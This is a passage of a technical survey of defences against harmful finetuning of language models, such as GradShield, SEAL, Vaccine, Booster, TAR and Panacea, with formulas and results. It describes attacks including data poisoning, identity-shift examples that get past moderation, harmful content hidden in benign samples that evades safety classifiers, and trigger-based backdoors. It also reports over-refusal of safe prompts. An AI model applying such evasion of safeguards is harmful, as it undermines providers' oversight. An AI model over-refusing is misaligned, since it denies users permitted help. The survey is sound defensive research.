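2. If it fails, score every example, then fit the scores with a single bell curve and with a mixture of two.
3. If the mixture fits much better, set the cut-off between the two groups. Otherwise set it two standard deviations above the mean.
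4. Finetune the original model again on the examples below the cut-off, and test both its safety and its performance on the customer's task.
5. Lower the cut-off if the model is still unsafe, or raise it if the model performs too badly, and try again. After a set number of rounds, reject the upload.

Unlike SEAL, this filter therefore keeps all the data in a clean upload that passes the first test, and it should reject an upload that is entirely harmful.

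In the main experiments, Hu and colleagues finetuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 dialogue summaries from the SAMSum dataset plus 100 harmful examples, a harmful ratio of 0.09. The harmful examples came from one of three sources. LAT-Harmful pairs harmful questions with answers that follow the instructions directly. The Anthropic red-teaming data is milder. The identity-shift examples contain no toxic wording and are of the kind that Qi and colleagues used to get past moderation tools. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, and the last column averages five runs.

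| Method | LAT-Harmful | Red-teaming data | Identity shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98 | 16 | 75 |
| OpenAI moderation filter | 75 | 21 | 29 |
| Llama Guard (Meta's safety classifier) | 7 | 11 | 53 |
| SafeInstr | 93 | 0 | 8 |
| SEAL | 98 | 15 | not tested |
| GradShield | 1 | 6 | 1 |

GradShield did best on two of the three datasets but lost to SafeInstr on the red-teaming data. Its score on the summaries was about the same as with no defence. Each rate comes from only 100 harmful questions, and OpenAI's filter appeared to make the red-teaming result 5 points worse, which gives some idea of the noise. The test also counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, but GPT-4.1's ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 agree with it on LAT-Harmful, where they fell from 4.96 to 1.04.

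Data with a higher harmful ratio needed more rounds of filtering. At a ratio of 0.3, one round reduced attack success to 2%. At 0.5, one round reduced it to 26% and a second to 1%. At 0.9, attack success was 95% after one round and still 25% after two.

Hu and colleagues also tried once to evade their score by changing how the harmful answers began. Attack success after filtering was 7%, so the score doesn't depend entirely on the opening word. But this adaptive attack is fairly mild, and they explicitly exclude encoded data and backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that appear only in response to particular inputs. The whole procedure depends on the safety test, which they treat as a gold standard.

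Scoring takes about as long as one pass of finetuning, which Hu and colleagues describe as 25% extra on a typical run of four passes. That figure excludes the retraining needed when an upload is contaminated. The provider then finetunes, scores the data and finetunes again, which takes about nine passes instead of four.

### How SEAL compares with its successors

In these tests, SEAL did no better than no defence on LAT-Harmful and only a point better on the red-teaming data. Hu and colleagues don't describe how they set SEAL up, and the choice of trusted data and the fraction kept could both change the outcome. A filter can also remove most of the harmful examples and still score badly. Ten harmful examples were enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, so a filter that removes 90 out of 100 may leave a model almost as unsafe as one that removes none.

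SEAL had a higher average win rate than SafeInstr on both main models in Shen and colleagues' experiments, but SafeInstr had lower attack success on both datasets where the GradShield experiments compared the two. Shen and colleagues measured preferences between answers, which may explain part of the difference. Their harmful data may explain more. It apparently came from the same red-teaming collection that raised attack success to only 16% in the GradShield test, although they used 22,000 examples and the GradShield test used 100. SEAL's original tests included nothing comparable to LAT-Harmful.

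GradShield's inventors also ran this comparison themselves, as Li et al. did when they compared their token-level method with whole-example filters.

### Benign data that weakens refusals

*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looks for the examples that do the most damage in wholly harmless datasets, on which SEAL made little difference.

Zhang and colleagues first asked whether benign finetuning makes a model stop recognising harmful requests or makes it comply despite recognising them. They estimated one direction in the model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and another that separates compliant answers from refusals. After benign finetuning, Llama-3-8B's activations on harmful requests moved considerably along the compliance direction and very little along the harmfulness direction. Harmful and harmless requests remained easy to tell apart from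 the activations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises harm but has become more compliant in general. The activations do still contain the distinction, but this alone doesn't prove that the model uses it when deciding how to answer.

To find the compliance direction at layer $l$, DataShield takes $N$ harmful requests $u_i$, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. If $h_l(u, a)$ is the average activation over the words of answer $a$, the direction is

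$$v_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_l(u_i, a_i^{\text{accept}}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_l(u_i, a_i^{\text{refuse}})$$

Some layers separate the two kinds of answer better than others. DataShield picks a layer by measuring what share of the variation along $v_l$ lies between the two kinds rather than within them. It then scores each training example by how far it shifts the model along this direction, and removes the examples with the largest shifts.

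Zhang and colleagues tested this with three models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on Alpaca and a similar harmless dataset, Dolly, so the harmful ratio was zero. Training on high-scoring examples significantly degraded safety, while training on low-scoring ones largely preserved it. The risky examples tended to be open-ended questions with long answers, and a customer who wants a more helpful assistant probably needs many of these.

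### Reweighting examples during training

A provider can also keep every example and reduce the influence of suspicious ones. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, a different team from GradShield's, do this with a method called the Bayesian Data Scheduler. At each step the model trains on a batch of trusted examples and a weighted batch of the customer's examples. The scheduler then adjusts each customer example's score $w_i$:

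$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - c\,\sigma_i\Big(\ell(\theta; z^i) - \sum_{k}\sigma_k\,\ell(\theta; z^k)\Big) + \text{noise}$$

where $c$ is a step size and $\sigma_i$ is the example's softmax weight, as in SEAL.

SEAL's memory-saving version follows the same rule on average, apart from the noise. The two methods differ mainly in how they use it. The scheduler's trusted data consists of refusals to harmful questions, so a high loss is much more likely to indicate a harmful answer than when SEAL used SlimOrca as its trusted data. The scheduler also applies its weights in the same training run, and the provider never has to choose a fraction of the data to drop.

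Hu and colleagues finetuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples from SST2, the film-review task, with harmful examples from BeaverTails mixed in. At a harmful ratio of 0.1, the harmful score was 33.7% with ordinary finetuning, 8.3% with Booster and 1.2% with the scheduler. At a ratio of 0.9, it was 75.9% with Booster and 1.5% with the scheduler. Task accuracy with the scheduler was as good as with the other methods or slightly better. The defence also held when the harmful examples and the refusals came from different datasets.

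Much of this protection comes from the refusals rather than the weights. At a ratio of 0.3, Hu and colleagues measured a harmful score of 11.2% when they trained on both datasets without weighting, compared with 1.2% for the full method. Ordinary finetuning reached 61.7% even at a ratio of 0.2. The Bayesian theory seems to contribute even less than the weights. The method works best with no prior assumption about the weights, and each of the five informative priors tested raised the harmful score to 20% or more.

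The low scores may come with more over-refusal. On XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming wording, the finetuned model refused 21.2% of the safe prompts outright. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the base model but do not report its refusal rate, so it is unknown how much the scheduler contributes.

They also compared the scheduler with three filters. At a harmful ratio of 0.1, asking a language model to judge each example left a harmful score of 35.2%, and SAFT, which looks for unusual activations, left 27.6%. DSIR, the word-matching method, left 56.1%, well above the score for ordinary finetuning, probably because it selects text resembling the trusted data, which here was full of harmful questions.

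SEAL's selector has to be retrained for every upload, so Hu and colleagues also built a version in which a 125-million-parameter language model predicts an example's weight from its text. They trained it on SST2 and applied it without further training to a news classification task, where the harmful score was 2.8%. A selector that can be reused this way would suit a finetuning service much better.

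Mixing in refusals without any further safeguard becomes unreliable as contamination grows. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, found that SafeInstr's harmful score on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open-weight model from Google, rose from 3.1% at a harmful ratio of 0.05 to 37.5% at 0.25. They attribute this to conflict between two gradients, one computed on the customer's data and one on the safety data. The two were almost unrelated when the customer's data was clean, and pointed in increasingly opposite directions as the harmful share grew. SafeGrad makes the same kind of comparison as GradShield, but for a whole batch during training. If the gradients conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the customer's:

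$$g_{\text{user}}' = g_{\text{user}} - \frac{g_{\text{user}}\cdot g_{\text{align}}}{\lVert g_{\text{align}}\rVert^2}\, g_{\text{align}}$$

The harmful score at 0.25 was 4.2% with this correction and a safety objective that keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original aligned model.

*Antibody* combines reweighting with preparation before finetuning. In the alignment stage, it looks for weights around which the harmful loss $L_{\text{harm}}$ is flat, so that a small change cannot reduce it by much. It measures the lack of flatness as the largest reduction available within a distance $\rho$:

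$$L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) = L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\lVert\phi-\theta\rVert \le \rho} L_{\text{harm}}(\phi)$$

Each step follows the gradient of the ordinary refusal loss $L_{\text{align}}$, plus $\lambda$ times the gradient of $L_{\text{sharp}}$:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{a - \nabla L_{\text{sharp}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{align}}}{\lVert\nabla L_{\text{sharp}}\rVert^2}\right\}$$

The constant $a$ sets how much flatter the loss must become at each step. If refusal training already flattens it that much, $\lambda$ is zero and the update is unchanged. With a constant $\lambda$, the update would be the same as Booster's.

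On a flat part of the loss, harmful examples produce small gradients, so they have little influence when finetuning begins. But the weights may move off the flat part as training continues. In the finetuning stage, *Antibody* therefore weights the examples in each batch, relying on what the aligned model has already learned about safety to identify the harmful ones:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\beta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} w_i\,\nabla\ell(\theta; z^i)$$

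where $B$ is the number of examples in the batch and $w_i$ is small for those that look harmful. This depends on the first stage having worked, because a model whose alignment has already failed would be a poor judge. The tests included GSM8K, the school mathematics task, at a harmful ratio of 0.2. Larger uploads generally made models better at mathematics and less safe, and *Antibody* reduced the harm while keeping task accuracy competitive.

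### Dropping tokens and keeping the rest

To decide which parts of an example to remove, Li et al. first examined where in an answer the damage occurs. They compared a finetuned model's predictions for each token with those of a safe model and a deliberately misaligned one. The largest shifts towards the misaligned model came in the first few tokens, where a model commits to refusing or complying, but some came later. Ignoring the first five tokens of every answer during training improved safety but made the model worse at the customer's task.

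Their method, TOSS, chooses the tokens individually. It trains one reference model on harmful data, with weights $\theta^h$, and another on good examples of the customer's task, with weights $\theta^u$. The score of token $y_t$ is its loss under the task model minus its loss under the harmful one:

$$s(y_t) = -\log P(y_t;\ \theta^u) + \log P(y_t;\ \theta^h)$$

where both probabilities are conditional on the request and the earlier tokens. A token with probability 0.5 under the harmful model and 0.05 under the task model scores $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. If both models give it the same probability, it scores 0. TOSS ranks all the tokens in the dataset, ignores a fixed fraction with the highest scores, and trains on the rest.

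An extended version, TOSS-Pro, trains the harmful reference model further on the examples that look most harmful, which improved safety again. But the provider still has to choose what fraction of the data to remove, as with SEAL, so a clean dataset loses as many tokens as a contaminated one of the same size. The method also needs good examples of the customer's task from a source other than the upload.

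### Harmful material inside ordinary examples

Most tests of these filters use datasets in which each example is either entirely harmful or entirely benign. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied examples that mix harmful and legitimate material. They tested two classifiers that providers could use to screen uploads, IBM's Granite Guardian-3.0-8B and Google's ShieldGemma-9B. Both blocked substantially fewer harmful examples when the harmful material was mixed with legitimate material than when it stood alone. An and colleagues call this a stress test and don't claim that it defeats every detector.

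They did not run SEAL, GradShield or the Bayesian Data Scheduler on such data. All three methods give each example a single score, so the legitimate part of an example can mask the harmful part, but how badly the methods would do is unknown.

The hidden material was still effective. Ordinary finetuning of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct led to an attack success rate of 31.8% when only 1% of the training examples were affected, and 51.5% when 5% were.

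An and colleagues propose a token-level remedy called DR-SFT (dual-reference supervised finetuning). It compares two fixed models, the original aligned one and a copy that the provider has deliberately misaligned by training it on 2,500 unsafe examples. If these give a token the probabilities $p_t$ and $q_t$, DR-SFT computes

$$c_t = 1 - 4\min\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ \frac{p_t}{p_t+q_t}\right)$$

and multiplies the token's ordinary gradient by

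$$(1-c_t)\ \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa(c_t r_n - r_p)}}$$

where $r_p$ and $r_n$ are the logarithms of the current model's probability for the token divided by $p_t$ and $q_t$ respectively. The constant $\kappa$ is only 0.001 in the experiments, which keeps the fraction on the right close to one half. The rule then reduces to a simple weight for each token:

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{2p_t}{p_t+q_t}\right)$$

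DR-SFT gives a token full weight if the aligned model assigns it at least as high a probability as the misaligned model does. If the aligned model assigns 0.02 and the misaligned model assigns 0.5, the weight is about 0.08, so the model being finetuned learns very little from that token. Unlike TOSS, DR-SFT doesn't need examples of the customer's task or a fixed fraction of tokens to drop.

The next table shows attack success rates in per cent when every training example contained hidden harmful material. The harmful material was the same for both tasks.

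| Model | GSM8K: ordinary finetuning | GSM8K: DR-SFT | SAMSum: ordinary finetuning | SAMSum: DR-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 42.2 | 1.3 | 77.2 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 81.2 | 33.3 | 83.3 | 40.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 91.5 | 42.0 | 90.0 | 75.4 |

DR-SFT beat the two other defences tested in every case, though it usually lowered the score on the customer's task by one to three points. But only the Llama result on GSM8K looks like a solution. With 1% of the examples affected, DR-SFT roughly halved the attack success rate for Qwen, to 16.3%. When the harmful examples stood alone, it held attack success on the same benchmark between 1.8% and 3.9% for all three models, so hidden material remains much harder to handle, even at the token level.

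The method can detect only the kinds of harm that its misaligned copy has learned. An and colleagues point out that if an attacker uses other kinds, the two reference models may give similar probabilities, which removes the signal. Training the copy on 250 unsafe examples instead of 2,500 raised attack success on BeaverTails from 14.3% to 19.8%.

They also tested backdoored models, which matter for any provider that relies on a safety test before release. After ordinary finetuning, one Llama model complied with 1.8% of harmful requests in a standard test and 85.5% when the trigger was present. GradShield would probably have released this model at its first step, without scoring any examples. DR-SFT reduced the 85.5% to 26.3%.

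A finetuning service can combine these methods, add new safety tests and reject an upload that keeps failing them. These steps don't help once a model's weights are public. Of the methods above, only *Antibody*'s alignment stage would leave any protection in the weights.

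## Training against simulated damage before release: Vaccine, Booster and TAR

Vaccine, Booster and TAR are applied at the alignment stage, so a provider can train the model once and use it for every customer. To simulate the damage, Vaccine only disturbs the model's activations, while Booster takes one step of harmful finetuning and TAR takes 64.

### Vaccine: the worst small change to the activations

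Huang, Hu and Liu designed Vaccine to counter the drift they had measured in the activations that encode refusal examples. A provider cannot predict which way a customer's data will push those activations, so Vaccine trains the model to withstand a push in the most damaging direction.

It adds a perturbation $\epsilon_l$ to the output of each layer $l$ and solves

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(w, \epsilon;\ x_i, y_i)$$

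where $x_i$ is a harmful question, $y_i$ is a safe answer, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss on that answer with the perturbations $\epsilon = (\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_L)$ in place. The inner part looks for the perturbation that makes the refusals least likely. The outer part looks for weights $w$ that keep them likely anyway.

The bound $\rho$ limits the length of all the perturbations taken together, so the layers share one allowance. If the loss is roughly a straight line near the current activations, the worst perturbation is

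$$\epsilon_l = \rho\, \frac{\nabla_{e_l}\mathcal{L}}{\lVert(\nabla_{e_1}\mathcal{L}, \dots, \nabla_{e_L}\mathcal{L})\rVert}$$

where $e_l$ is the output of layer $l$. In a model with two layers, gradients of length 3 and 4 and a bound of $\rho = 2$ would give perturbations of length 1.2 and 1.6. The larger share goes to the layer where a change would raise the loss faster.

Each training step needs two passes through the model:

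1. Run a batch of refusal examples, find the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, and compute the perturbation.
2. Run the same batch again with the perturbation added, find the gradient with respect to the weights, and update them.

The finished model runs without any perturbation. On Llama-2-7B, the second pass raised the time per step from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds and added almost no memory.

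A larger $\rho$ gives more protection but makes the model worse at the customer's task. When Huang and colleagues raised it from 0.01 to 10, the harmful score after finetuning fell from 54.4% to 44.2%, and accuracy on the film-review task SST2 fell from 94.4% to 89.0%. The direction of the perturbation matters too. Random noise strong enough to reduce accuracy to 73.8% still left a harmful score of 56.0%.

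The main experiment in the Vaccine paper finetuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 SST2 examples at a harmful ratio of 0.1. The harmful score was 48.2% with Vaccine and 55.2% with ordinary alignment. At a ratio of 0.2, the gap was smaller, with scores of 56.6% and 60.0%. These scores are high partly because the initial alignment was weak. The ordinarily aligned model scored 48.6% even after finetuning on clean data. The papers on Booster and T-Vaccine repeated the comparison at a ratio of 0.1 with much better-aligned models. Vaccine reduced the score from 33.7% to 28.3% in one and from 30.9% to 23.8% in the other. At this ratio, Vaccine therefore lowered the score by 5 to 7 points in all three papers, although the scores differed widely between them.

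### Perturbing only some of the layers

*Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that Vaccine was perturbing too many layers. Perturbing about the first 20 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers gave a harmful score of 14.6%, compared with 23.8% for perturbing all of them. The last ten layers also had relatively small gradients on harmful answers, which suggested that gradient size could be used to choose layers without trying every combination.

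Their method, T-Vaccine, measures the length $s_l$ of the harmful loss's gradient at each layer and turns these lengths into probabilities:

$$p_l = \frac{s_l}{\sum_{k=1}^{L} s_k}$$

At each step, it samples eight layers using these probabilities, perturbs and trains only those, and freezes the rest. It recalculates the probabilities from time to time. Unlike Vaccine, it needs some harmful answers, but 200 were enough in the experiments.

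T-Vaccine's harmful score rose from 15.0% at a harmful ratio of 0.1 to 48.3% at 0.4, where Vaccine scored 59.9% and ordinary alignment 79.2%. Freezing layers also reduced memory use from 34.3 to 23.5 gigabytes, little enough for a consumer graphics card. T-Vaccine changes both which layers it perturbs and how many it trains at once, so better-placed perturbations may not explain the whole gain.

### Booster: one harmful step ahead

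Vaccine's training data contains only refusals. Booster also uses harmful answers, and it simulates a change to the weights rather than the activations. If $f(w)$ is the loss on refusal examples and $h(w)$ is the harmful loss, Booster solves

$$\min_{w}\ f(w) + \lambda\left(h(w) - h\left(w - \alpha\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}\right)\right)$$

The expression inside the last $h$ is the model after one simulated step of harmful finetuning. Dividing the gradient by its length makes $\alpha$ the distance moved. The large bracket is the fall in harmful loss that this step would cause, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily to penalise that fall. The defaults are $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 5$.

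An exact solution would need second derivatives. Huang and colleagues avoid them by ignoring the way the simulated step itself depends on $w$. With $w'$ for the weights after that step and $\eta$ for the learning rate, the update is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\Big(\nabla f(w) + \lambda\big(\nabla h(w) - \nabla h(w')\big)\Big)$$

This takes three passes: one for the refusals, one for the harmful examples, and one for the harmful examples again after the simulated step.

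Consider a model with a single weight, $w = 2$, and a harmful loss of $h(w) = w^2$, leaving the refusal loss aside. The harmful loss is 4 and its gradient is also 4. The simulated step moves the weight to 1.9, where the loss is 3.61, a fall of 0.39. The gradient there is 3.8, so with $\eta = 0.1$ the real update is

$$w \leftarrow 2 - 0.1 \times 5 \times (4 - 3.8) = 1.9$$

From a weight of 1.9, another simulated step would reduce the harmful loss from 3.61 to 3.24, a fall of 0.37. Harmful finetuning has become slightly less effective, but this is because the weight moved to a flatter part of the curve, where the harmful loss is already lower.

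Something similar seems to happen in real models. Ordinary alignment raised Llama-2-7B's harmful loss from 1.58 to 3.92, while Booster raised it only to 1.74. The Booster model therefore predicted harmful answers almost as well as it had before alignment. It still refused because it predicted refusals far better, with a loss of about 0.02. During later finetuning, the ordinary model's harmful loss dropped quickly and ended well below Booster's. Huang and colleagues had not expected Booster's low starting loss and offer only a conjecture to explain it. The low starting loss suggests that Booster leaves most of the harmful knowledge in place.

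Hu and colleagues compared their scheduler with Booster's harmful score of 8.3%, which was for Llama-2-7B at a harmful ratio of 0.1. At a ratio of 0.2, Booster's score rose to 25.5%.

The score also rose with the size of the upload. In the next table, the harmful ratio is always 0.1 and the scores are percentages. Every run made 20 passes over the data, with ten examples per update.

| Examples | Updates | Ordinary alignment | Vaccine | Booster |
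|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 13.6 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 33.7 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| 1,500 | 3,000 | 63.9 | 53.6 | 20.1 |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 74.0 | 66.7 | 33.6 |
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 75.3 | 73.8 | 50.9 |

By 5,000 updates, Vaccine's advantage had almost disappeared, and the Booster model gave harmful answers about half the time. The larger uploads also contained more distinct harmful examples, so the table doesn't separate the effect of longer training from that of more data.

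Booster did little to protect a model finetuned on general instructions, which had a harmful score of 36.7%, compared with 40.7% under ordinary alignment. This may be because the finetuning run was long, with 100 passes over 700 examples, or 7,000 updates.

Booster's results depend heavily on its settings. A simulated step of 0.01 gave a harmful score of 4.7%, but a step of 0.5 gave 72.4%, worse than the 31.8% with no simulation. Setting $\lambda$ to 100 was equally damaging. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the best settings differ between tasks, which is a problem because the provider has to choose them before seeing any customer's task. Booster does, however, need few harmful examples. With 50, the harmful score was 5.1%, but with 20 it was 54.0%. Booster lengthened alignment from 0.54 hours to 1.86.

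A finetuning service can add further protection while it trains on the customer's data. Huang and colleagues combined Booster with their earlier method, Lisa, which alternates between training on refusals and on the customer's data. On the school mathematics task GSM8K, at a ratio of 0.1, the harmful score was 9.5% with Booster, 10.0% with Lisa and 2.0% with both. Accuracy fell from 18.1% with Booster alone to 13.6% with both.

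### TAR: 64 steps ahead

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, assume an attacker who may finetune the downloaded model for something like 500 steps, but who won't spend a significant fraction of what it would cost to train a new one. TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, begins with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, and tries to make that safeguard survive:

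$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term measures how badly the safeguard has suffered after an attack, averaged over a set of simulated attacks. The second protects the model's general ability. One update works like this:

1. Starting from the current weights $\theta$, finetune for 64 steps on data chosen for the simulated attack. This is the inner loop.
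2. At intervals along the way, compute the gradient of $L_{\text{TR}}$ on examples that the simulated attack did not use, and add these gradients together.
3. Return to $\theta$ and compute the gradient of $L_{\text{retain}}$ on harmless text.
4. Update $\theta$ with both gradients, then start again with a new simulated attack. This is the outer loop.

Computing the exact gradient would require tracing how a change in $\theta$ alters all 64 steps of the attack. TAR uses a shortcut similar to Booster's. It treats the attack's total change to the weights as a constant and applies the gradients from the attacked model directly to the original one.

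The term that retains ability has two parts:

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[L_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2\Big]$$

$L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting harmless text $x$. The second term penalises the model when its activations $h_\theta(x)$ on that text move away from those of $\theta_0$, the model before this training.

Tamirisa and colleagues tried an $L_{\text{TR}}$ that rewarded a high harmful loss after the attack, but the model learned to make the loss jump during the first few attack steps, and the simulated attacker then brought it back down. Huang and colleagues tried a similar term before settling on the one in Booster, and their model collapsed into repeating a single word.

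TAR instead uses one of two losses, depending on the safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, the loss falls as the attacked model spreads its probability more evenly over all possible next tokens. For refusals, TAR uses direct preference optimisation, a loss that falls as the attacked model increasingly favours a refusal over a harmful answer.

TAR takes a lot of computing. Each outer update simulates a 64-step attack, so the 750 updates in the knowledge experiments took 48,000 attack steps and the 100 in the refusal experiments took 6,400. Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model of 8 billion weights on eight 80-gigabyte NVIDIA A100 graphics cards. They reduced the computing by treating each point along an attack as the end of a shorter one. Simulating every length from 1 to 64 separately would take 2,080 steps per update. They list the computing needed to scale to larger models as a limitation.

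### TAR's results on refusals and knowledge

To test TAR on refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked the model in five ways, each with ten passes over 541 harmful conversations (roughly 170 to 340 updates). Prompts designed to get around refusals then succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the original model.

This small gain came with large drawbacks. The model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, fell from 8.1 to 6.3. Before any finetuning, the same prompts succeeded 31.4% of the time against the TAR model and 14.7% against the original. Releasing the TAR version would therefore have made the model easier to misuse without finetuning.

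TAR was much better at suppressing knowledge. On multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing scores 25%, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5%. The TAR model scored 28.1% before any attack and an average of 35.2% after 26 different attacks. Each attack lasted 500 steps, and most used dangerous material. With the best of the other methods, the score recovered to 61.3%. General knowledge declined here too, from 67.3% to 54.7% on questions about other subjects.

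People could still finetune the model for harmless purposes. Training on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its biosecurity score by only two points. But Tamirisa and colleagues warn that if a well-meaning user's data includes the suppressed subject, the finetuned model may perform poorly in general.

They also report that resistance varied against parameter-efficient finetuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA, and against some learning rates outside the simulated range. Every simulated attack in the knowledge experiments updated all the weights, so a defence trained only against full finetuning may be unreliable against LoRA.

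Developers can close some gaps by adding the missing attack to the simulation. A two-phase attack had broken an earlier version of TAR, restoring the biosecurity score to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version of it to training, the full-length attack reached only 29.7%, and resistance to the other attacks also improved. This approach helps only with attacks developers have already thought of.

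Resistance to attack was consistent for 500 steps, but at 1,000 it depended on the order of the attacker's data. The first version of the paper did not show this because a software library had overridden the random seeds, so the tests reused data orders from training.

Liu and colleagues tested TAR as a defence for finetuning services, using Llama-2-7B and a harmful ratio of 0.1. Its harmful score of 19.2% fell between those of Vaccine and T-Vaccine, but it used almost twice as much memory as T-Vaccine.

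### Protection within the simulated range

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, sort fifteen defences by the model of the attacker built into their training. Vaccine and T-Vaccine train against any perturbation $\delta$ in a bounded set $\Delta$:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ L_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta)$$

Booster and TAR compute the weights $\theta'$ that a simulated attack would produce and add a penalty $R$ for what has gone wrong there:

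$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta')$$

Neither formula covers a model that has moved beyond $\Delta$ or $\theta'$. Vaccine trains for perturbations up to size $\rho$, but real finetuning may shift the activations further. Even within that limit, the training is approximate because it estimates the worst perturbation by treating the loss as linear. Booster flattens the harmful loss one step away from the released weights, but the loss may be steep a hundred steps away.

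The protection can last for more finetuning steps than the defence simulates. Booster simulates a single step and was still useful after 2,000 updates, although each batch of ten contained only one harmful example on average. TAR simulates 64 steps and held up fairly well for 500. Tamirisa and colleagues varied the simulated attack from 8 to 64 steps and found that longer simulations gave longer resistance.

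Simulating longer attacks takes a lot of compute, though. TAR used 48,000 simulated steps to resist attacks of 500 real ones, and an attacker can double the length of an attack by running another 500. Zloczower and colleagues kept finetuning models protected by Vaccine, Booster and four other defences, and every model was more harmful at the end than at release.

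## Panacea: a weight change added after finetuning

Panacea corrects a model's weights after harmful finetuning and before the provider deploys the model, whereas Vaccine, Booster and TAR prepare the model before finetuning. Wang and colleagues presented Panacea at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

### More finetuning, and random noise

Two experiments led Wang and colleagues to this approach. In one, they finetuned three models on data that was 10% harmful. One model had been aligned by ordinary training on refusals, one with Vaccine and one with RepNoise. The models began with different harmful losses. As finetuning went on, the loss fell and the harmful score rose in all three, although more slowly in the two aligned with Vaccine and RepNoise.

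*Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) had already found the same weakness by varying the customer's training settings. Vaccine and RepNoise both failed when the learning rate was high or training made many passes over the data. A provider can't simply forbid such settings, because some tasks need them for good accuracy.

In the other experiment, Wang and colleagues took a model that harmful finetuning had already damaged and added random noise to its weights, at intensities of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Stronger noise raised the harmful loss and lowered the harmful score, but it also made the model worse at mathematics. Accuracy on GSM8K was about 16% without noise and 0.7% at an intensity of 0.1.

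Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that changing the weights can return a model to a safe state. A less encouraging explanation is that noise breaks the model, leaving it unable to give useful answers, harmful or not. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it raises the question of whether a better-chosen change could lower the harmful score without hurting performance on the customer's task.

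### Choosing the direction

Let $h(w)$ be the harmful loss of a model with weights $w$, measured on the provider's own harmful dataset, and let $g(w)$ be its loss on the customer's data, including any harmful examples in the upload. Panacea looks for weights $w$ and a perturbation $\varepsilon$ that solve

$$\max_{w}\ \max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert\le\rho}\ \lambda\big(h(w+\varepsilon)-h(w)\big)-g(w)$$

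The bracketed term is the rise in harmful loss when the provider adds $\varepsilon$. The bound $\rho$ limits the perturbation's size. Without it, the provider could raise the harmful loss indefinitely by making the perturbation larger. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much this rise matters compared with fitting the customer's data.

With $w$ fixed, only $h(w+\varepsilon)$ depends on the perturbation. For a short step it is approximately

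$$h(w+\varepsilon)\approx h(w)+\varepsilon\cdot\nabla h(w)$$

The product on the right is largest when $\varepsilon$ points in the same direction as the gradient and uses the whole permitted length, so

$$\varepsilon^*=\rho\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}$$

Suppose a model has two weights and the gradient of its harmful loss is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. With $\rho=1$, the best perturbation is $(0.6, 0.8)$, which raises the harmful loss by about $0.6\times3+0.8\times4=5$. A step of the same length in the direction $(0.8, -0.6)$ would leave the loss roughly unchanged, since $0.8\times3-0.6\times4=0$.

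This also shows why random noise works poorly. On Llama-2-7B, Panacea's perturbation covers about 25 million parameters. With that many, a short random step typically changes the harmful loss by about 1/5,000 as much as a step of the same length in the direction that raises it fastest, and is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. Noise strong enough to affect the harmful loss reliably would probably also disturb much else in the model.

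### Training towards a steep slope

Panacea computes the perturbation while it finetunes the model. Each training step works like this:

1. Take a batch of the customer's data and compute $\nabla g(w_t)$.
2. Take a batch of harmful data and compute $\nabla h(w_t)$.
3. Scale the harmful gradient to length $\rho$ to get $\varepsilon_t$, and compute the harmful gradient again at $w_t+\varepsilon_t$.
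4. Update the weights with learning rate $\eta$:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\eta\Big(\lambda\big(\nabla h(w_t+\varepsilon_t)-\nabla h(w_t)\big)-\nabla g(w_t)\Big)$$

After $T$ steps, the provider adds the last perturbation and deploys the result:

$$w_{\text{deployed}}=w_T+\varepsilon_{T-1}$$

The perturbation plays no direct part in the deployed weights until then. The earlier ones serve only to compute the updates.

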